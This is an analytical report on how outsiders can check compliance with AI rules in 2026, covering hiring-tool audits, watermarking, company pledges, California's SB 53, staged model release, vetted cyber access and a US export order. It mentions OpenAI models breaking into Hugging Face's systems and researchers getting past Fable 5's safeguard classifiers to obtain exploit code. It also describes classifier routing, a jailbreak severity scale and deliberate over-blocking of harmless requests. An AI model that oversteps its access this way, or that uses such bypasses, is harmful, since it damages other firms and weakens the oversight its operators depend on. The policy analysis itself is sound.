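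The published audits are also likely to be the favorable ones. An audit divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. An employer with a bad result may prefer risking a city fine to publishing evidence that could be used to sue it.

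Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue). The city keeps no public collection, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. If it also rejected 20 women who did not state their sex, the true ratio is 0.70.

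The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Applicants often cannot tell that software rejected them, so few would have known to call.

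This is rare evidence of how often a regulator misses violations, although the comptroller called the problems only potential. If all 17 were real, the city caught about one in 17. At that rate, a fine deters an employer only if it is more than 17 times what the employer gains by breaking the law. The maximum fine for one year-long violation is $547,500, so an employer that saved more than about $32,000 a year would still gain on average. The real detection rate is probably lower, because the city never checked most employers. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

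### Marking AI-generated content

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, and professional users of AI to visibly label any deepfakes they make with it. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators more than a year before these duties applied, so their results are a baseline and do not measure compliance.

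They made at least two images with each generator, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for hidden marks and read each provider's documentation. Nineteen generators (38%) used machine-readable marks, but five of these marked only some images. Nine added a visible label, but five of these let users remove it, some only on a paid plan. The other four (8%) added a label that users could not remove.

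Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40 generators. Many of those 40 were built on models whose developers had a watermark, but the mark often did not carry over to the new product. The researchers could recognise only marks that a provider had documented or a public tool could detect, so they would have counted a secret watermark as missing.

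Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up, *Drowning in AI Slop*, soon after the duties took effect on 2 August 2026. They generated 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular tools and uploaded them to four social media platforms on 21 September. Nine of the ten tools added machine-readable marks. This is weak evidence that the law changed anything, because the result is close to the eight in ten found among developers in 2025 and the two groups of tools were different. Systems already on sale also had until 2 December to comply.

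The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The table compares this with an earlier test (Mantzarlis, 2026) that used content generated by models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

| Platform | Labelled in the earlier test | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

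Instagram's improvement is too large to be explained by chance, though the two tests used different files. The platforms also stripped most of the original marks from the uploaded files, so anyone who downloaded a video and posted it elsewhere would usually pass it on unmarked.

The same team collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Of the 500, 400 came from searches for politically sensitive words such as "war" and "flood", and 43 of those 400 were deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. The researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted a post as artificial only if it showed clear signs. They also often disagreed about a case before discussing it, which suggests that the EU's definition of a deepfake is hard to apply.

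None of this shows that anyone broke the law, as the researchers acknowledge. The EU's platform law lists labelling as one possible way to reduce risk but does not strictly require it. The AI Act exempts people who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons. As in New York, an outsider often cannot tell whether an unlabelled post violates the rule or falls outside it.

Watermarks in text are even harder to check. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would embed one by using a secret key to slightly favour certain words. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, sorted the company's assurances by what it would take to test them. Anyone can confirm that the watermark adds no hidden characters, and users who looked found none. To test whether it lowers the quality of Claude's answers, researchers would need matching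 answers with and without it, which Anthropic has not released. Nobody outside the company can confirm that the watermark does not identify users. If Anthropic gave each customer a separate key, it could trace a text by finding the key that fits, and the text would look no different.

Nemecek and colleagues also tested the published method that Anthropic's watermark is based on, using two open-weight models. In ordinary prose, it affected the text no more than random variation did. In code, their detector did little better than guessing, because code allows few choices of wording. A provider could therefore mark all its output, as the law requires, and still produce code that detectors could not reliably recognise.

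The AI Act does not say how well a mark on AI-generated content has to work. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) notes that the Act names candidate techniques but sets no formats, protocols or measurement criteria. A voluntary code of practice on marking now adds commitments on testing, documentation and access to detectors, and the Commission judged it adequate in July, according to *Watermarking* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed the code by the time the marking duties began. Researchers will learn much more than they can from the number of signatures once signatories open their detectors to the public.

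### The White House pledges

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect their weights and report their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each question if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

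The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence of protection, not necessarily that the weights were unprotected. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves, and several of the 11 were not mainly developers of models. But at least one company had published something on each of the three security questions, so the others could probably say more without helping an attacker.

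Some high scores are misleading. The average score for marking audio and images was 92%, but eight of the 16 companies made no such models and got their points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information, but fewer than half could show that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government.

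The wording of the pledges made scoring difficult. For example, companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta earned that point for partnerships with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Two researchers separately scored every answer using the same documents and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. A company could therefore honestly believe it had kept a promise that its critics think it broke.

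### Seoul and the EU's code for general-purpose models

Each of the 20 companies that signed the 2024 Seoul pledges promised to publish a safety framework. That promise is easy to check, and about a dozen had kept it by the end of 2025. The companies also promised to hold back models that are too risky. Counting releases does not show whether they did, because a company may release a model after judging the risk acceptable or hold one back for commercial reasons.

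The EU published a separate code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, so refusing to sign is not a breach. Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office but do not have to publish them in full, so the office can judge compliance much better than independent researchers can.

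The best evidence so far on compliance with the code comes from the AI Office's requests for information in the autumn of 2026. The requests show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published statements did not contain the information the regulator wanted, but they do not establish whether either company broke the code.

### The first year of SB 53

Anyone can check whether a developer has published the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, but the incident reports are secret and exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state's Office of Emergency Services will write an anonymised summary of them each year, starting in 2027, so the public cannot yet know how many incidents companies reported in 2026.

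The number will be hard to interpret even then. If the summary shows three reports, there may have been only three incidents, or thirty that companies mostly didn't report. An increase the following year could mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies had become more honest. The state would need another source, such as outside researchers or whistleblowers, to estimate how many incidents went unreported.

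SB 53 did not cover the best-known incident of the year, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, so a company can comply fully with the law in a year when its models break into another firm's computers. State senator Scott Wiener called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

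Before SB 53 took effect, the American advocacy group ARI warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie report of November 2026 are more hopeful about the law, but they still say that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In their view, the state also still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be.

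That choice matters a great deal for enforcement, because SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework. Suppose the Toronto company promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model with "high cyber capability and significant autonomy". It then releases a model without those safeguards. The model is very good at hacking, but the company says its autonomy is not significant. A critic could accuse the company of breaking the law, but neither the critic nor a court could settle the matter from the framework's wording. If the framework had named a test and a score, an outsider would need only the test result to settle it.

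### What outsiders can count

Almost all the figures in these studies describe documents or labels that companies make public. Outsiders usually cannot observe the conduct behind them.

| Rule | What outsiders can count | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| New York's hiring law | Posted audits and notices | Which employers use a covered tool; audits that employers never published |
| EU marking duties | Marks in files; labels on posts | Undisclosed watermarks; how a provider assigns its secret keys |
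| White House pledges | Statements in company documents | Whether staff do what the documents describe |
| Seoul pledges and the EU code | Signatures; published frameworks | Why a company released a model or held it back |
| SB 53 | Published frameworks and transparency reports | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use |

Scores based on what companies publish can be too low or too high. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, while one that describes excellent security it does not have gets full marks. This scoring also encourages companies to publish more, whether or not they behave better. The image and upload tests are stronger evidence because the researchers examined what the systems did.

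Governments could fix some of this cheaply. New York could require every large employer to state whether it uses a covered tool. A missing statement would then be a violation in itself, and the city could investigate a false one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits centrally in a standard format. Wang and colleagues want each pledge to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept it. With these changes, outsiders could learn something from a company's silence, but someone with access to the company would still have to check that its statements are true.

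### What went with higher compliance

Companies complied best where the required action also served their own interests. All 16 signatories of the White House pledges reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Many of the companies that marked their images also run social networks or search engines, which benefit from being able to recognise AI-generated content. Compliance was worst where disclosure could hurt the company, such as publishing an unfavourable bias audit or describing its security.

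The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, also scored higher on the White House pledges, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed early scored higher too, but this seems to be mostly the same effect, since six of the seven earliest signatories belonged to the forum and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%.

Forum members may keep more of their promises for reasons other than membership. They are among the largest developers, with more staff to write public documents, and the pledges suited their business better than that of a company such as Salesforce. Sixteen companies are too few for any statistical method to separate these explanations convincingly.

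The studies provide even less evidence on whether binding rules work better than voluntary ones. Companies scored an average of 53% on the voluntary White House pledges, while researchers found audits at about 5% of employers under New York's law, which carries fines. These figures are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues knew which companies had made the pledges, but nobody knows how many employers the New York law covers. The employers also had a legal reason to keep bad results private. A better test would measure the same companies before and after a rule takes effect, alongside similar companies that the rule does not cover. Researchers could repeat the 2025 test on the same 50 image generators now that the deadline for older systems has passed, though they would still need a comparison group that does not sell in the EU.

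## Staged release and vetted access in practice

Whether holding a model back helps is easier to judge from individual releases than from counts across many companies.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a text from its opening words. It published the weights of four versions in turn, from the fewest parameters (learned numbers) to the most.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters |
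|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. According to RUSI, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, expected the technology to mature within a year or two and thought people could then use it for propaganda.

Between steps, OpenAI shared the larger versions with research partners and looked for signs of misuse. By November it had found no strong evidence of any. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible the model's texts were. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next one down 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, so the final step made the text only slightly more convincing. Another group showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector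 recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that other researchers could not check its results. The delay was also easy to get around. In August 2019 two graduate students published their own copy of the largest version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train.

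The staged release of GPT-2 produced useful research on credibility and detection, but whether it prevented any harm is less clear. The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never much use to propagandists. The second explanation seems more likely, because no wave of misuse followed the full release.

### Mythos Preview and its first users

In 2026, Anthropic staged access according to who the users were. On 7 April it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, through Project Glasswing. These organisations maintain widely used software and were meant to fix its flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also needed time to develop safeguards, because it believed no company yet had any strong enough for a public release.

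On 2 June Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

The public version, Claude Fable 5, came out a week later. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The company had therefore taken nine weeks to develop safeguards it was willing to rely on, but the repairs were taking much longer.

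### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Outsiders can follow repairs only for the flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source software and reported to its maintainers. The table combines figures from Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), a copy of the company's public dashboard posted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures collected in Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
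|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Between the two dates, Anthropic's total rose by about 150 reports a week, and the number of known patches by about 23. Reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, to about 4,500. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

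Some reports, however, don't need a patch. By late May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without human review, at the maintainers' request. Independent experts had reviewed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and found that about 91% were real but only 62% were that severe. Some patches also go unrecorded because maintainers don't announce them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts fewer fixes, 217. Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes any flaw if maintainers later published a patch for it. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, makes a stronger point about the quality of the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected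 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

Even the higher figure covers only open-source software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic says that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). But this figure comes from a survey of some partners, and fewer than half of them disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

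In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected that outsiders have to take such claims on trust. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this objection for the open-source flaws. The company publishes a hash of each report and reveals the details once the maintainers have had time to respond. Anyone can then check that the details match the hash, according to the company's guide to the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). A match shows that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that anyone fixed it. The partners' findings have no such public record.

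Attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. Attackers exploit only a small share of any year's flaws, so this low count does not show that the head start worked.

The early access probably helped companies that employ engineers to fix their own code. It did much less for volunteer-run projects, some of which asked Anthropic to slow down. Customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, also patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so defenders seem to have lacked people to make repairs more than they lacked access to the best model. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

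Anthropic has since tried to speed up the repairs. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it announced $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. From January 2027 the company also plans to publish serious flaws after 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The usual period is 90 days. A shorter deadline should make some maintainers act faster, but where they cannot, attackers will learn about flaws that are still open.

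### One model sold as two products

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both launched on 9 June, share one underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to the public and initially offered Mythos only to Glasswing partners. A request to Fable goes through these steps:

1. Safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems, check whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one.
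2. If they find nothing, Fable answers.
3. If they flag the request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead and the user receives a notice.

Glasswing partners used Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology limits but keep the cyber ones.

At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. The announcement gives no separate figure for wrongly blocked requests. If the classifiers interrupted 5% of sessions, and one session in a thousand was malicious, at least 98% of the interrupted sessions would be harmless.

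Individual users' experiences can also differ widely from the average. A novelist might never notice the classifiers, but at launch they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Switching these requests to a weaker model is at least less disruptive than refusing them, because the user still gets an answer.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. It sorts cyber requests into four groups:

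- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water supply, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), which they also block for the public.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, much of which they still block.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging and installing patches, which they should allow but sometimes block by mistake.

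A report of a weakness in these safeguards led to the US order that took both models offline in June. Anthropic then trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Because both products use the same model, vetted users don't have to wait for a separate one, and Anthropic can adjust the limits without retraining. But anyone who stole the weights would get the model without its classifiers.

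### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI introduced its vetted access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply for whole teams. Approved users faced fewer restrictions on security work, while OpenAI could send other users' suspicious requests to an older model. By June, OpenAI also had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. RUSI reports that some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had received or how freely they could test a model.

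At first, Anthropic itself selected the users of its strongest cyber model. In October it merged Glasswing with an existing programme for security professionals and opened the combined programme to applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | None by default |
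| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations allowed to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The highest-risk authorised tests | 25 |

Todd reports the results of simulated multi-stage attacks that Anthropic ran to test the limits. In the public version, the classifiers blocked the first request every time. They blocked 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of 50, as many as with no safeguards. Classifiers under Red Team Access still block actions such as deploying ransomware, but for most other hacking tasks at that tier, the main protection is vetting users and monitoring what they do.

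### What the checks on users miss

Anthropic asks applicants for several kinds of evidence, each of which leaves a gap.

| Check | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; a registration number for an organisation | A real person with bad intentions, or someone who later borrows the account |
| Organisation | For red teams, security certificates, credits for published flaws, test reports or client references | A front company that does some genuine work, or a dishonest employee |
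| Purpose | A description of the work; in-house red teams also confirm that system owners authorise each test | A false description, or a forged authorisation |
| Account security | A declaration that the organisation uses measures such as multi-factor login | A false or outdated declaration |
| Logging | Stored requests and answers | Misuse divided among several accounts, and harm done before anyone reviews the logs |

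Identity checks deter casual criminals and help investigators trace an account. They are much less effective against a government, which can supply genuine documents and a real company. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is too little time for a thorough investigation. Red Team Access gets a longer review and requires stricter evidence, but that requirement also makes it harder for a new firm to qualify. A small testing company without a recognised accreditation needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers.

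Approving an organisation doesn't verify who is using its account. When the June order barred foreign nationals, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking a passport at application would not have solved this for a company account shared by many employees. The user limits on the upper tiers help because they leave fewer accounts to steal or resell.

Logging is the only one of these checks that covers what users do after approval. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, but some organisations have exemptions, which members of the vetted programme can use for internal work.

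These gaps matter more as access widens. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced cyber tools. If it approved 100,000 of them and one in a thousand was malicious or had lost control of its account, attackers could use the tools through 100 accounts. Keeping the group small would reduce that risk but leave most defenders without the tools.

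### A draft scale for safeguard failures

Safeguards will sometimes fail, and developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious a failure is. On its return in July, Fable came with a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which Anthropic was developing with Glasswing partners. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the failure takes an attacker beyond existing tools
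- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The total determines one of five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

| Level | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational | The attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, whatever the other scores |
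| CJS-1 | Low | Some gain, with a low total |
| CJS-2 | Medium | Some gain, with a moderate total |
| CJS-3 | High | Some gain, with a high total |
| CJS-4 | Critical | The highest totals, as when a public method disables safeguards across many kinds of attack |

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example at the bottom of the scale, in which the model gives help already found in common tutorials.

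Adding the scores can understate a narrow but devastating failure. If a model revealed one unknown flaw in software that every bank uses, the failure would score low on breadth. Anthropic therefore allows reviewers to raise the calculated level but not lower it.

The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw just before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but revealing it today would give them nothing new. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but scores fall as competitors release more capable models, even if the overall danger is rising. A government might also want a score for the absolute harm an attacker could do.

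A developer also has an incentive to give its own failures low scores. Independent scoring would help, particularly if governments use the scale to decide when to restrict a model. So far Anthropic has promised only to start work on countermeasures immediately if a failure falls in the most severe class.

### Who gets protected first

Supporters of early access can point to the repairs at companies like Mozilla. They can also argue that outsiders benefit, because a hospital in Brazil is safer when the maker of its operating system fixes a flaw, even if the hospital never uses Mythos. That argument applies to shared software but not to a program that only one country's tax office uses, because the office's own engineers would need access to the model.

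The benefit also depends on users installing updates. Attackers can study a patch to work out which flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. A head start for large software companies can therefore put slower organisations at greater risk unless they get help with updating.

The choice of partners also favours large populations. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to protect the most people quickly, but an electricity company that serves all of Norway would fall far short of that figure. The October programme is fairer in this respect, because a town's water company or an independent researcher can apply.

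RUSI's commentary focuses more on who sets the tiers, what the published criteria are and what an organisation can do about being excluded. Early access also has commercial value, so a company that chooses its partners influences competition in their industries. Countries that feel excluded have another reason to build on open-weight models.

Anthropic now publishes its criteria and lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days. But it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and it reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. A European grid operator that wants its most dangerous systems tested may therefore need approval from a foreign company working with a foreign government.

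An independent body could hear appeals and publish how many applicants from each country and sector gained access, without needing to see the model or the applicants' secrets. In an emergency, the developer could choose the first partners itself and explain its choices to the body afterwards, since waiting for a committee would use up the time that early access is meant to provide.

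## The 2026 US order suspending two deployed models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to take Anthropic's commercial AI model Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. The same order covered Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version for selected partners.

### The voluntary review

Federal testing of new models was already common. In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put speed ahead of guardrails.

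On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had walked away from a draft with a 90-day review, and the final version allows up to 30 days, Tom's Hardware reports. The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up three things:

1. **A classified test** of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
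2. **Early government access.** A developer can choose to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
3. **Joint selection of trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose who else gets the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run before the partners get access. The order sets no limit on how long the public then has to wait.

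Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified US test with the EU's published criteria. A developer can calculate whether its model exceeds the EU's computing threshold, but has to ask the US government whether the model meets the classified test.

Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This disclaimer does not cover the rest of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

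### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Given their prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them.

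On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it exported either model or gave any foreign person access to it. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter's text four days later.

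The June order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China. A public rule often follows. The June letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world and a product that nobody had previously needed a licence to sell.

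The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Users' locations would not have been enough, because the export rules broadly define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore barred a French engineer on a work visa in Boston but not an American student in Lyon. Many requests also come from other companies' software, and for these Anthropic knows which customer sent the request but not who will read the answer. Wilful violations of export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison, so leaving the models running while the company looked for a solution would have been risky. Anthropic shut them off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not restrict.

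### How access came back

The government relaxed the order in steps. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who was using the model, because the partners were few and known.

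On the same day, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

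| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected partners | Not yet announced |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet announced |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure | Small group of partners known to the government |
| 1 July | Public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Unchanged |
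| 8 July | Public | Not reported | Government clears a broad launch |

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a stricter safeguard classifier. Anthropic also announced four commitments. It would:

- give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its fixes for testing
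- assign staff and computing power to joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic describes these commitments as a mixture of existing practice and its own new proposals, not as terms the department imposed, so it is unclear whether the government would have lifted the order without them. Officials can tell whether Anthropic keeps the first three, but the public mostly cannot.

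### How dangerous the bypass was

The government never published a detailed case for the order, though its outline is fairly clear. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If users could get past Fable's classifiers, anyone with an account might have had those abilities. Mayer Brown, though sceptical of the legal reasoning, accepts that public information supported the concern about foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes how the White House has handled AI releases, concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly.

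Anthropic answered that the researchers had only unlocked routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution. It tested other models on the flaws from the Amazon report and found that many weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

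The tests are good evidence about the examples in the report, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have done with the same technique, which is what officials had to worry about on 12 June. CAISI's view supports Anthropic, although it comes from Anthropic's own account. If the company is right, the suspension achieved very little, because anyone could have found the same flaws with models that stayed on sale. A short pause to check would have been easy to defend, but keeping Fable offline for more than two weeks is harder to justify, since Anthropic's comparison with other models needed only a few prompts and some expert review.

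### Speed, precision and reversibility

The government was able to stop public use of both models within hours because Anthropic hosted them itself, was an American company and obeyed at once. If the company had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the same letter would have had almost no effect on people who had already downloaded them.

The shutdown was also easy to verify, since anyone could check whether Fable was still available. If Anthropic had kept serving Americans, officials would have needed a way to check how well it screened out everyone else. But officials could not tell from the public shutdown whether foreign employees were still using the models inside the company, so they had to rely on Anthropic's word or an inspection.

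The order was fast but imprecise. It restricted people by nationality, although the reported problem was a way of prompting the model. If Anthropic had been able to apply it exactly, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a Canadian paralegal lost access. The classifiers already rerouted requests to a weaker model, so a narrower order might have required Anthropic to do this for every cybersecurity request until it had a fix. That would have inconvenienced programmers but left the model available for other work. The actual order also cut off organisations that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, and even the approved American ones lost access for two weeks.

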